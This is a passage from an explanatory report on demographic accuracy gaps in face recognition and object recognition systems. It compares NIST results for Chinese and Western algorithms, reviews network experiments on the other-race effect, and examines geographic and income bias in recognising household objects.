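This explanation fits the small comparison well, since a shared collection would give every algorithm an advantage on Caucasian faces and extra local photographs would reduce that advantage in the East Asian algorithms. It fits the large comparison less well, because the shared advantage there was on East Asian faces. The explanation also depends on local collections that the researchers never saw.

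### NIST's test of 2019

Thirteen years after the competition, Grother and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 189 algorithms from 99 developers and 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American police records, applications for visas and immigration benefits, and border crossings.

To compare countries, NIST ran 126 of the algorithms on good-quality portraits of applicants for immigration benefits. It compared about 442,000 portraits with a similar number showing other people, making 195 billion comparisons in all. It chose applicants from 24 countries that have had little long-distance immigration, so that country of birth could stand in for race. For each algorithm, NIST used a single threshold throughout, set to give 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons of white men in American police photographs.

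The most informative results come from comparing people of the same sex, similar age and same country. Someone travelling on a stolen passport would choose one belonging to a person who looks like them, so testing with random pairs makes a system seem safer than it is. For one algorithm, the false match rate within every country was more than ten times as high for these similar pairs as for random ones.

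False match rates were usually highest for people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. They often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. False non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of three, and in the police photographs they were lowest for Black people. An algorithm can therefore be poor at telling the members of a group apart but good at recognising each of them in a second photograph.

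Some algorithms from China did not follow the usual pattern. The report gives detailed results for one of these, Yitu-003, by the Shanghai company Yitu, and for an algorithm from Imperial College London. The table shows some of these results, converted from logarithms to false matches per 100,000 comparisons between men aged 35 to 50 from the same country.

| Country of birth | Imperial-002 (UK) | Yitu-003 (China) | Imperial's rate divided by Yitu's |
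|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| China | 102 | 3.0 | 35 |
| South Korea | 107 | 10 | 11 |
| Japan | 89 | 14 | 6.5 |
| Vietnam | 148 | 11 | 13 |
| Nigeria | 47 | 11 | 4.3 |
| Somalia | 676 | 251 | 2.7 |

Imperial's algorithm made 30 times as many false matches on Chinese faces as on Polish ones, while Yitu's made about the same number on both. The gap between Chinese and Polish faces therefore depended heavily on the algorithm, but it did not reverse with Yitu's.

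NIST set the thresholds using white men as the reference group, so almost any algorithm should make about 3 false matches per 100,000 in the Polish row. If a Chinese algorithm were bad at telling white faces apart, NIST would have given it a stricter threshold, and its rate on Chinese faces would then have been far below 3. Yitu's rate of 3.0 on Chinese faces suggests that its algorithm distinguishes faces about equally well in both groups. However, *Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (Grother, 2022) lists higher false match rates in Europe for some Chinese algorithms among the 2019 findings.

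Yitu's algorithm also did better than Imperial's on every other group in the table, including Nigerians and Somalis, whom a Chinese company has no obvious reason to have photographed in large numbers. Some of its advantage is therefore probably general quality, and the NIST team counted it among the most accurate algorithms they had tested. But its lead was by far the largest on Chinese faces, and it made more than three times as many false matches on South Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese faces as on Chinese ones. If this algorithm has a vantage point, it seems to be Chinese rather than East Asian, as you would expect if its training photographs came mainly from China.

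### Chinese algorithms without the advantage

Two algorithms are too few to represent two regions, so results from other Chinese developers are also relevant. Grother and colleagues name Megvii, Meiya, Hikvision, Dahua, X-Laboratory, Yitu and Shanghai University's film academy as developers whose algorithms had much lower false match rates on East Asian faces than usual. Tencent's algorithm showed the same benefit, but less clearly for South-East Asian faces. Star Hybrid's showed it only in comparisons that involved Chinese people, which again suggests that the benefit depends on something narrower than region.

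Other Chinese algorithms, including those from DeepGlint and SenseTime, which were among the more accurate, had the usual high false match rates across East Asia. The NIST team concluded that it is "not sufficient for an algorithm to be developed in China". The report is inconsistent about AlphaFace, citing it as an example of low East Asian rates in one place and of high rates in another. SenseTime's results also need some caution because its threshold, set on police photographs, produced high false match rates for nearly every group when applied to the immigration portraits. Even so, the differences between groups resembled those of most other algorithms.

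The regional pattern did not hold for South Asia. The few algorithms that NIST understood to come from developers in India and Bangladesh did no better than usual on South Asian faces. This is weak evidence because there were so few algorithms, but it is what you would expect if the advantage comes from access to local photographs, since a small company in India may train on the same public collections as everyone else.

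The same reasoning could explain why the Chinese developers differ from one another. A company with a large domestic collection of faces would gain an advantage on Chinese faces, while one that relied on public collections would not. Even a collection from Beijing may contain few Asian faces, as the mostly Caucasian CASIA-WebFace does. The NIST report's only information about these companies' training data is that Yitu said, at a meeting in London in 2017, that its data included on the order of a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. NIST did not know whether that was all of Yitu's data, and had no comparable figure for the Chinese algorithms that lacked the advantage.

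Grother and colleagues treated location only as a proxy for training data and "did not make efforts to explain the technical reasons" for their results. NIST's press release goes a little further than the report. It says that algorithms developed in Asia showed no dramatic difference between Asian and Caucasian faces, but doesn't mention the Chinese algorithms that did show one. In the same release, Grother called the results an encouraging sign that "more diverse training data may produce more equitable outcomes".

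Yitu's billion photographs of Chinese people make a very large collection but not necessarily a diverse one. They could explain the low false match rate on Chinese faces, but on their own they would probably not help with Nigerian faces. Either Yitu also had varied photographs from elsewhere, or training on so many faces taught its algorithm features useful for people in general. The NIST results are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

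### How the threshold changes the measured gap

The 2011 and 2019 studies found differences in the same direction, although they measured different things. In the large comparison of algorithms from 2006, Phillips and colleagues compared the races at equal false match rates, which in effect gives each race its own threshold, and measured how many same-person pairs each algorithm accepted. Grother and colleagues kept one threshold for everyone and measured how the false match rate varied.

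Operators nearly always use one threshold for everyone, because a system usually cannot adjust it to the person in the photograph. The NIST team therefore criticise academic studies that compare groups at equal false match rates. Such comparisons hide the differences in false matches and misstate the false non-match rates that people would experience.

At its single threshold, Imperial's algorithm made 102 false matches per 100,000 comparisons of Chinese men, against 3.4 for Polish men. An analyst could raise the threshold for Chinese men until their rate also fell to 3.4, but the algorithm would then reject more genuine pairs of their photographs, which would raise its false non-match rate. If few genuine pairs scored just above the old threshold, that rise would be small, and an algorithm with a 30-fold difference in false matches could look almost fair.

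Averaging over all thresholds can hide the problem more completely, as it did for the algorithm with a near-perfect AUC that Cavazos and colleagues tested. According to the NIST report, their four algorithms made about ten times as many false matches on Asian faces as on Caucasian ones at a single fixed threshold. A buyer who saw only the AUC would conclude that race made no difference, even though the same software, used at a border, could wrongly accept many more impostors among East Asian travellers.

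The choice of measure may also explain an apparent contradiction about Megvii, the Chinese company behind the Face++ service. NIST lists Megvii among the developers with low false match rates on East Asian faces, but in the test by Wang and colleagues, Face++ was slightly more accurate on Caucasian faces than on Asian ones. Wang and colleagues measured overall accuracy, which combines false matches with false non-matches, and used deliberately hard pairs of photographs from the web. NIST counted only false matches, in well-lit portraits. Megvii may also have submitted a different version of its software to NIST.

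On three different measures, applied to systems from three periods, at least some East Asian systems leaned less towards Caucasian faces than Western systems did. Among the commercial services, for example, Amazon's leaned further towards Caucasian faces than either Chinese one did. The size of the difference is much less certain than its direction, ranging from a few percentage points in the test of commercial services to more than 30-fold between Imperial's and Yitu's algorithms.

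### Measurements since 2019

NIST now publishes a summary table that would allow the same comparison for newer algorithms. For each algorithm, the table gives the false match rate for people from East Asia divided by the rate for people from Eastern Europe. Both rates are geometric means over ten groups (five age groups for each sex), which keeps one group with a very high rate from dominating. For example, if two groups have rates of 1 and 100, the ordinary average is 50.5 and the geometric mean is 10. A ratio of 1 means the two regions have equal rates, and a ratio below 1 means the rate is higher for Eastern Europeans.

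If origin still matters, Chinese algorithms should have lower ratios than Western ones. The table, last updated in March 2025, doesn't list the developer's country or training data. Anyone comparing regions has to look up where each company is based, and still wouldn't know what data it used for training.

Differences between groups remained large after 2019. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes 2022 results in which NIST divided the false match rate of an algorithm's worst group by the geometric mean of all its groups. This ratio ranged from about 6 for some algorithms to more than 300 for others. For false non-matches, the ratio was almost always between 1 and 2. Corsight, which was promoting its progress on bias, scored 1.01 for false non-matches but 20.63 for false matches. These figures reflect differences in age and sex as well as race,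 so they do not measure racial gaps alone.

A more recent example concerns one-to-many search, in which a system compares one photograph with everyone in a database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives figures for an unnamed algorithm. When the woman in the photograph was not in the database, the algorithm was about 200 times as likely to find a false match for an East Asian woman as for an Eastern European woman. For West African women, it was about 19 times as likely.

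Part of this comes from the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. A larger group gives the algorithm more chances to make a false match. As a rough correction, we can assume that false matches come from the same group as the woman whose photo is searched, and rise in proportion to that group's size. The East Asian group was 3.4 times as large as the Eastern European one, so the 200-fold difference falls to about 60-fold. The West African group was much smaller than the Eastern European one, so its 19-fold difference rises to about 50-fold. On this estimate, individual East Asian and West African women were about equally hard for the algorithm to tell apart, and both were much harder than Eastern European women.

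This example shows that a very large gap can still occur, but not how common such gaps are or whether they depend on where an algorithm was developed. None of the figures cited here that were published since 2019 separates Chinese developers from Western ones, so the clearest evidence of a regional difference still comes from algorithms about seven years old.

### A counterexample from multimodal models

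General-purpose vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can also judge whether two photographs show the same person. Unlike the algorithms that NIST tests, these models are not trained mainly to tell individuals apart. A benchmark from January 2025 included two such models, InternVL-Chat-v1.5 from China and LLaVA-NeXT-34B from a project that began in the United States. Both were released in 2024.

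| | Caucasian faces | Asian faces | Gap (Caucasian minus Asian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-Chat-v1.5 | 76.62% | 69.67% | +6.95 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 71.12% | 66.35% | +4.77 points |

Both models do better on Caucasian faces than on Asian faces, but the gap is 2.18 points larger for InternVL, the Chinese model, than for LLaVA. If the models had inherited their developers' vantage points, LLaVA should have had the larger gap. InternVL is still more accurate than LLaVA on Asian faces, so someone in China choosing between them for this task would have reason to prefer it.

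InternVL's larger gap between Caucasian and Asian faces may come mostly from its being better at the task overall, so it doesn't show that the Chinese model has a more Western vantage point. Someone guessing whether two photographs show the same person is right half the time, so the useful part of each score is the part above 50%. For InternVL, that is 26.62 points on Caucasian faces and 19.67 on Asian faces, so it keeps 74% of its advantage over guessing when the faces are Asian. LLaVA keeps 77%, which is almost the same. Either both models lean towards Caucasian faces, or the Asian photographs were harder for both.

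The models' components also make it hard to call one Chinese and the other American. LLaVA-NeXT-34B uses a vision encoder (the part that turns an image into numbers) from OpenAI, but its language model is a version of the Chinese company 01.AI's Yi-34B. Shanghai AI Laboratory built both the vision encoder and the language model in InternVL-Chat-v1.5, but trained the encoder largely on international collections of web images, such as those assembled by the German non-profit LAION.

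The encoder probably matters most for this task, because the language model can only use the facial detail that the encoder passes on. The American model has an American encoder, and the Chinese model has a Chinese encoder that learned mostly from images gathered outside China. If so, it is not surprising that both models lean towards Caucasian faces.

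## Face recognition networks trained on one race at a time

Comparing finished algorithms from China and the West could not show why they differed, because companies differ in much more than their training photographs. A researcher can isolate the effect of the photographs by training two otherwise identical networks, one on white faces and one on Asian faces. If each network does better on the race it was trained on, only the training photographs can have caused that pattern.

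Experiments like this show that a one-sided training set is enough to give a network an other-race effect, but it is much less certain that a balanced set removes it.

### Early simulations

The psychologist Alice O'Toole and colleagues ran the first simulations in the early 1990s. They trained a small network to reproduce pictures of faces, most from one race and the rest from another, and then gave it new faces from both. It reproduced the majority race's faces more accurately. Its versions of the minority race's faces also looked more like one another, so a very simple learning system showed something like the effect people describe when they say that people of another race "all look alike".

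Furl, Phillips and O'Toole (2002), in *Face recognition algorithms as models of the other-race effect*, compared 13 algorithms to find out how experience with mostly one race must shape an algorithm to produce the effect. Algorithms that learned features to describe their training faces as fully as possible did better on the minority race, perhaps because faces unlike the rest of a collection stand out. The other-race effect appeared only when training on mostly one race also reshaped the features to tell individual faces apart.

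The results favoured what the researchers called a developmental contact hypothesis. According to this version of the contact hypothesis, early experience determines which features a person uses, and those features then limit how well the person can tell other faces apart. Seeing more faces of one race is not enough on its own. McKone and colleagues' evidence for a critical period in childhood, published 17 years later, fits this version well.

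Modern face recognition networks learn nearly all their features by training to tell individuals apart, so the 2002 results suggest they should develop the effect.

### Reversing the effect

Tian and colleagues tested this with VGG-Face, a widely used network. They could still download photographs of 2,271 people in its training set, of whom 1,984 (87.2%) were white, 211 were black and 52 were Asian.

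The researchers tested how well VGG-Face's features worked for each race by freezing every layer except the last. They trained the last layer to identify 300 new people, 100 from each race, using 100 photographs of each person, and then tested it on 50 other photographs of each person. Because the last layer was trained on equal numbers of photographs from each race, any gap in accuracy between races had to come from the frozen features or the photographs. The test is similar to having an adult who learned in childhood which features to use meet equal numbers of people from each race.

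The network identified the right person 77.6% of the time, compared with 0.33% for guessing. It was more accurate on white people than on Asian people, by 0.55 standard deviations. It was also more accurate on white people than on black people, but that difference was smaller and not quite statistically significant.

A single network cannot show whether the features or the photographs were responsible, so Tian and colleagues trained three more versions with the same design. One was trained on photographs of 304 white people, one on photographs of 304 Asian people, and one on photographs of 152 people of each race. Each training set contained about 104,000 to 109,000 photographs. They then tested all three versions on photographs of 100 new people of each race.

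They also varied the loss function, the rule that scores a network's mistakes during training. The standard rule, softmax loss, may give too little weight to people who are rare or hard to recognise, and focal loss gives hard examples more weight. The table gives the gap between the races in standard deviations.

| Training set | More accurate on | Gap, softmax loss | Gap, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
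| 304 white people | White faces | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 304 Asian people | Asian faces | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 152 of each | No significant difference | 0.16 | 0.13 |

A gap of 0.56 means the network recognised the average white person more accurately than about 71% of the Asian people. With a third loss function, ArcFace, the gaps were 0.49 for the white-trained network and 0.30 for the Asian-trained one.

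With softmax loss, the interaction is roughly 0.56 + 0.38 = 0.94 standard deviations. The average of the two gaps is only 0.09 in favour of white faces, so the two sets of test photographs were probably about equally hard. The gap fully reverses direction here, which it mostly did not do in the commercial comparisons.

Focal loss can give more weight to a rare group, but it can't help with a group that is missing from the training set. Because each network was trained on only one race, the experiment doesn't show whether a better loss function would improve recognition of a race that made up, say, 5% of the training set.

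Tian and colleagues call this retraining, but don't specify whether they started from VGG-Face's existing weights or from scratch. If they started from scratch, the experiment compares three networks trained on different data from the start, and it would not show that later training can reverse what a network has already learned.

### Face space inside the network

Tian and colleagues also looked for the crowding that psychologists' face space model predicts for less familiar races. They ran the test photographs through the original VGG-Face and recorded the output of the layer just before the last, which turns each photograph into a long list of numbers. Each person's average list is a point in the network's face space. The researchers measured how far each point was from the average of everyone they tested:

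distance = √Σ(xᵢ − mᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the i-th number in the person's list and mᵢ is the average of that number across everyone. They also calculated how strongly each person's list correlated with the lists of other people of the same race, since a high correlation means the network represents the people as similar.

White faces were farthest from the average and least similar to one another, as the theory predicts. The network also tended to be more accurate on people farther from the average, with a Pearson correlation of 0.579, so distance accounted for about a third of the variation in accuracy between people. Accuracy tended to be lower for people who looked more similar to others of their race, with a correlation of −0.458.

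*Distinct patterns of neural response to faces from different races in humans* (2023) reports a similar pattern. A network trained to tell individuals apart separated the races most clearly in its last few layers, where it also performed better on white faces.

Crowding separates white faces from the other two groups, but it doesn't explain the results for black faces. VGG-Face had seen about four times as many black people as Asian people, so black faces should have been more spread out than Asian faces. Instead, they were closer to the average and more alike. If crowding determined accuracy, the network should then have been worse at recognising black people than Asian people, but its accuracy on the two groups did not differ significantly.

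The correlation also pools all three races, which weakens it as evidence. People with distinctive faces may be easier to recognise whatever their race, which would produce a correlation even if crowding did not contribute to the gap between races. A stronger test would be to check whether Asian faces spread out in the network trained on Asian faces. Tian and colleagues measured face space only in the original VGG-Face, so their experiment shows that training data changed accuracy, but not that it did so by changing the spacing of faces.

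### Much larger gaps from different photo collections

In *Deep Learning for Face Recognition* (2019), Nagpal, Singh and colleagues found a far larger effect with white and black faces. They trained two copies of the LightCNN-9 network from scratch, one on white faces and one on black faces. Each copy then judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with the threshold set to give a false match rate of 1%. The table shows the share of same-person pairs that each copy accepted.

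| | White faces | Black faces |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on white faces | 79.2% | 34.3% |
| Trained on black faces | 28.9% | 84.3% |

The interaction is (79.2 − 34.3) − (28.9 − 84.3) = 100.3 percentage points. No comparison of commercial systems comes close to this.

Much of each network's advantage on the race it trained on probably has little to do with race. All the white faces came from one collection, CMU Multi-PIE, and all the black faces from another, MORPH. Each copy of the network therefore did best on new people from the collection it had trained on, photographed with the same kind of camera, lighting and background. Multi-PIE also supplied about 130 photographs of each of 336 people, while MORPH supplied about five of each of 10,409. A network could do badly on the other collection because it had never seen similar photographs.

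Nagpal and colleagues checked this by testing both copies on *Racial Faces in-the-Wild*, a set of web photographs by Wang and colleagues. On its white faces, the copy trained on black faces did about 22% worse than the copy trained on white faces. It had done 64% worse on the Multi-PIE photographs. The researchers conclude that race, not the photo collections, caused the drop. Neither copy had trained on the web photographs, so the check supports an effect of race. But the much smaller difference suggests that the collections account for much of the original gap.

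*A specialized face-processing model inspired by the organization of monkey face patches* has the same problem. Its model, based on face-processing areas in monkeys' brains, was better at identifying people of whichever race it had trained on, but the Asian and Caucasian training faces came from different collections. Tian and colleagues took the faces of both races from the same collection, VGGFace2, so the smaller gap they found is a better guide to the effect of race.

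Nagpal and colleagues also mapped which parts of the photographs each copy relied on. The copy trained on black faces relied mainly on the lips and the area above the eyes, while the copy trained on white faces used more of the whole face, especially its outline. A third copy, trained equally on both races, used both sets of regions. This fits the perceptual expertise account, but the copies might also have differed because the outline of the head was more useful in one photo collection than in the other. McCarthy and colleagues found a smaller effect in people, whose use of features hardly changed after a short course of training.

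### How the gap grows with experience

Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, varied the amount of experience instead of its racial mix. They trained 1,224 networks on white adults only, using 2 to 1,000 people and 1 to 300 photographs of each. Every network judged 80 pairs of white faces and 80 pairs of Asian faces. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5.

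| Training photographs | AUC on white faces minus AUC on Asian faces |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.016 (not significant) |
| 10 to 99 | 0.073 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 0.164 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 0.175 |

The gap grew because the networks improved quickly on white faces and slowly on Asian ones. Chien and colleagues think the effect develops in the same way in infants, but a network's training is too unlike a baby's experience to show whether this is true.

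All of these networks trained on white faces, so the experiment can't show whether the gap depends on the race of the training faces. Harder Asian pairs could also explain why the gap grew with training, because a network that is close to guessing will do badly on easy and hard pairs alike. This explanation is less likely because Tian and colleagues reversed the gap by training on Asian faces. According to Guy and colleagues, *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reported the same reversal.

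The networks also developed a gap between adult faces and the faces of babies four to six months old, which reached 0.191 with the most training. Networks may therefore be worse at telling apart any kind of face left out of their training, with race just one example.

Whether a network shows the other-race effect depends on what it learns to do as well as what it sees. *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features* (Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found the effect in networks trained to recognise faces but not in networks trained to recognise objects. A network that has never learned to tell individuals apart has no skill that could favour one race. The artificial-race experiments with people also suggest that the effect depends on learning to tell individuals apart.

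### Whether balanced training removes the gap

Tian and colleagues' half-and-half network is the best-known evidence that balanced training data solves the problem, but it is weaker evidence than the reversal. With 100 people of each race in the test, the 95% confidence interval around the gap of 0.16 is about −0.12 to 0.44. The true gap could therefore be zero, or larger than the 0.38 that the researchers treated as a clear effect in the Asian-trained network. A test of this size would miss a real gap of 0.2 more often than it would detect it.

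Larger experiments suggest that balanced training data reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it. Training on Wang and colleagues' balanced dataset removed more than half, but not all, of the gap between Caucasian and Asian faces. Guy and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Akbari and Dobs trained networks on both Asian and white faces. This "substantially" reduced the other-race effect, apparently because the networks developed a single face space that worked for both races.

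Some of the remaining gap may have nothing to do with training. In *Face Recognition Performance: Role of Demographic Information*, Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012) tested six algorithms on Black, White and Hispanic faces. The three commercial algorithms did worse on Black faces, and so did two algorithms that could not be trained because engineers had fixed their features in advance. The mix of training faces can't explain the weakness in those two. But the mix mattered too, because the one algorithm that the researchers could train became more accurate on a race when they trained it only on that race.

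Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) found in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* that a network trained only on African faces was less biased than one trained on a balanced set. If the training mix were the only cause of the bias, the first network should have strongly favoured African faces. The result makes sense if African faces were harder to recognise for some other reason, such as poorer photographs, and the extra training compensated. A network can also become less biased by getting worse at the groups it used to recognise best, so equal accuracy is not always an improvement.

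Cavazos and colleagues conclude from studies of people that faces of all races should be equally recognisable to a viewer who uses the right features for each. If they are right, it is unlikely that some races' faces are inherently harder to recognise, but training on equal numbers of photographs may still not produce equally good features. A network may need more examples of one race than of another, particularly if the photographs of that race are badly lit.

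It is also unclear what a training set should balance. Rosemblaum and colleagues trained networks on 64 combinations of the number of people and the number of photographs of each person. Accuracy never passed 75% with fewer than ten people or fewer than five photographs of each, however large the other number was. A set with equal numbers of white and Asian people could therefore still favour white faces if it had 100 photographs of each white person and four of each Asian person.

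### A mostly white training set with no clear gap

Unbalanced training doesn't always produce a detectable effect. Ritchie, Cartledge and Kramer (2023), in *Investigating the other race effect*, tested a network trained on about three million photographs of 7,485 people, 84.7% of them White. For each of 20 White and 20 Black celebrities, they measured how much closer together the network placed two photographs of that person than photographs of two similar-looking people. The difference between the races was not significant (p = 0.119), and the researchers concluded that the network was equally accurate for both.

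The data don't support such a firm conclusion. The difference was 0.50 standard deviations, nearly as large as the 0.55 that Tian and colleagues found in VGG-Face. Theirs was statistically significant and this one was not, mainly because they tested 100 people of each race instead of 20. Ritchie and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of 0.836, which means the data were almost as likely if there was a difference as if there was none.

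Some evidence suggests that the network was less dependable with Black faces. It separated the two kinds of pair for both races, but the average separation divided by its variation from person to person was 4.77 for White faces and 2.32 for Black faces. More variation could mean more errors at a strict threshold, even if the average separation were the same.

Still, the study is a reason not to assume that every unbalanced training set produces a large gap. A network trained on three million photographs may learn features that work for most people, including those from groups that made up a small share of the set. Nagpal and colleagues found something similar in three networks that other developers had trained on 10 million photographs or more. These networks performed well on both white and black faces but still had trouble with some age groups.

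Networks trained on a few hundred people of a single race are a poor guide to the size of the accuracy gap between races in commercial systems, which train on far more people and rarely leave out a race entirely. Tests of the large networks can also understate the gap if they use loose match thresholds. Nagpal and colleagues allowed 1,000 false matches per 100,000 comparisons, while NIST allowed 3 for its reference group.

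### How closely networks resemble people

Networks and people may learn in different ways, even if training causes the other-race effect in both. Researchers now study this by varying the kinds of images a network trains on, called its "visual diet", and checking which diet makes its judgements most like a person's.

Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, compared six networks with the same basic design, trained on different tasks using either real photographs or computer-generated images. They asked 864 people to rank pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked, and included pairs chosen to make the networks disagree. Networks trained on real photographs usually matched people's rankings better than networks trained on the same task with computer-generated faces. In one experiment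 this was true even when the test faces were computer-generated.

Three networks tied for the best overall match with people's rankings: one trained to identify people in photographs, one trained to infer the 3D shape, texture, pose and lighting of artificial faces, and one trained only to sort photographs into object categories. A network can therefore judge how similar faces look much as people do without being trained to recognise individuals, so human-like judgements are not good evidence of human-like experience. All six networks predicted people's rankings much less accurately than other people's rankings did. The study did not vary the race of the training faces, so it does not show whether a network trained mostly on Asian faces would judge similarity more like people in East Asia.

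Babies learn faces from very different input than any of these networks do. Abudarham and Yovel write in *A developmentally inspired computational model of face recognition that learns continuously* that a baby sees a few people over and over, in motion and from many angles, and meets others gradually. Face recognition networks usually learn from thousands of people at once. An ordinary network trained on one set of people and then on another tends to lose its ability to recognise the first set, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

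Abudarham and Yovel reduced this problem by having their model generate pictures of people it had already learned and mix them into its later training. The model learned up to ten characters from a television series and recognised their faces about as well as networks that had learned everyone at once. Engineers may need a similar precaution when they retrain a network to improve it on another race. If they used only Asian faces, the network could get worse at recognising white ones, much as the Korean adoptees in Europe ended up recognising Caucasian faces better than Korean ones.

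## Recognising household objects from different countries

Object recognition systems, which name the things in a picture, have a weakness similar to the other-race effect. They recognise soap, stoves and other household objects less accurately in photographs from Africa and parts of Asia than in photographs from Europe, and training them on photographs from more regions helps. This is good evidence that the origin of the training data matters. It is much weaker evidence for an effect of the developer's location, because nearly all the systems in the main study were American, and the one with a Chinese developer was trained on the same mostly Western photographs that developers use elsewhere.

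### Where the photographs come from

Many developers have trained object recognition networks on ImageNet or Open Images, two large public collections of labelled photographs. *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) estimated which countries the photographs came from, using web metadata and nearby text.

| Country | ImageNet | Open Images |
|---|---|---|
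| United States | about 45% | over 32% |
| India | 2.1% | 2% |
| China | 1% | 1% |

Six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60% of the Open Images sample. The researchers could determine the location of only about 2 million of its 9 million photographs, and of a smaller share of ImageNet's, so these figures are rough. But China and India have more than a third of the world's people, and no plausible error would bring their share of the photographs close to that.

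The researchers also asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web photographs of bridegrooms from their own communities. A network trained on ImageNet often labelled the bridegrooms as chain mail, a kind of armour.

Newer collections are far larger but have a similar slant. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, examined the captions in three web-scale collections that developers commonly use to train models such as Alibaba's Qwen-VL. Among English captions that named a place, 48.0% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to Africa and 1.8% to South America. More than half of the captions named no place. Countries with larger economies tended to appear more often, with a correlation of 0.82.

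The places named in captions varied greatly with the language. South America accounted for 26.4% of the places in Spanish captions, and Japan was the most common country in Japanese ones. A developer who keeps only English captions therefore discards many photographs from other parts of the world.

### Photographs from 264 homes

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs showing how people live at different incomes. Its photographers visited homes around the world and took pictures of the same things in each, such as beds, toothbrushes and stoves. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) used 20,455 of these photographs, from 264 homes in 54 countries, to test six systems on 117 kinds of object.

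Five of the systems were cloud services from the American companies Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. The sixth was a network trained on a Chinese company's dataset. Human judges counted a system as correct if any of its top five predictions matched the photograph's label.

On average, the systems were about 10% less accurate for households living on under $50 a month than for those living on more than $3,500. They were about 15 percentage points more accurate on photographs from the United States than on those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. The photographs came from an average of about five households per country, so the figure for any one country could depend on a few unusual households. The difference by income is more dependable, because all six systems did better on richer households.

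When shown a photograph of bars of soap in a Nepalese home, all six systems guessed food, including cheese, bread and cake. For a photograph of bottled soap in a British home, their guesses included sinks, taps and a soap dispenser. Most of these guesses were also wrong, but they were things you would find near soap.

### A Chinese network with Western photographs

The sixth system was trained on Tencent ML-Images, a collection that Wu, Chen and colleagues built mainly at Tencent's AI laboratory in Shenzhen (*Tencent ML-Images*, 2019). The system's 78.8% accuracy on ImageNet matches that of a network they trained, so the system was probably theirs.

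However, Wu and colleagues didn't collect any new photographs. They took about 10.7 million from ImageNet and 6.9 million from Open Images. If their selection had the same mix of countries that Shankar and colleagues estimated, the American share was roughly

0.61 × 45% + 0.39 × 32% ≈ 40%

and the Chinese share was about 1%. The network had a Chinese developer but an American and European history of experience, much like a face recognition network trained on the mostly Caucasian CASIA-WebFace.

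The Tencent network showed the same difference by income as the American systems, so that difference is a main effect. DeVries and colleagues reported country results only as averages over the six systems, so nobody can calculate an interaction between system and country from their paper.

The example photographs don't show whether models inherit their developers' vantage points either. For a photograph of spices in a Philippine home, the Tencent network's labels included condiments and sauces, while those from Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's services included drinks. But the labels from IBM's service also included condiments.

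Even separate figures for each system would be a poor test of whether developers pass on their vantage point, because the Tencent network was trained on so few photographs of Chinese homes. A better test would need Chinese systems trained on their developers' own photographs.

### Income, photographs and labels

Region and income are hard to separate in Dollar Street. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), Gustafson, Richards and colleagues counted the photographs from each region by household income.

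| Region | Low income | Medium income | High income | Low-income share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,141 | 1,443 | 280 | 55% |
| Asia | 1,362 | 8,673 | 1,424 | 12% |
| The Americas | 339 | 2,093 | 1,223 | 9% |
| Europe | 0 | 1,443 | 1,455 | 0% |

Comparing Africa with Europe therefore also means comparing poorer homes with richer ones. When DeVries and colleagues looked only at 2,221 photographs from India, accuracy still tended to rise with income. A well-off Indian household may own much the same soap dispenser as a British one. Training data could still be a cause, since web collections probably contain few photographs of poor homes in any country. But the result means a system's vantage point may favour a level of wealth as much as a region.

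To find out what made some photographs harder, Gustafson and colleagues had annotators compare about 14,000 of them with three typical examples of the same object and note the differences. They then calculated an error ratio for each kind of difference:

error ratio = (share of mistakes with the difference − share of all photographs with it) / share of all photographs with it

CLIP is an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. Unusual texture was 88% more common among its mistakes than among all photographs. In low-income homes, mistakes were most strongly associated with texture, a blocked view of the object, and dark lighting.

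Unusual texture could reflect a real difference in what people own, such as a sofa made of another material. Dark lighting, however, could make an object harder for any system to recognise, wherever its training photographs came from. Image resolution had almost no relationship with accuracy, so low-resolution cameras are not the explanation. One weakness of the annotations is that the typical examples were mostly photographs that a network had already recognised with high confidence, so "unusual" partly means unlike the images networks already recognise.

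Some of the apparent mistakes come from the labels. Dollar Street sometimes labels an object by its use, so a "refrigerator" can be a clay pot that keeps food cool, and a system that answers "pot" is marked wrong. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to compare the labels with the objects in the photographs and found an average mismatch of 38.25%.

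Gustafson and colleagues tested whether people from the region where a photograph was taken are more likely to accept its label than people from elsewhere. They used 2,476 photographs whose labels an annotator had already disputed. People from the region rejected 49.1% of the labels, and people from elsewhere rejected 46.8%, so many of the labels seem to be poor descriptions for everyone. The judges in the 2019 study were all in the United States, but this result makes it less likely that their location explains much of the gap.

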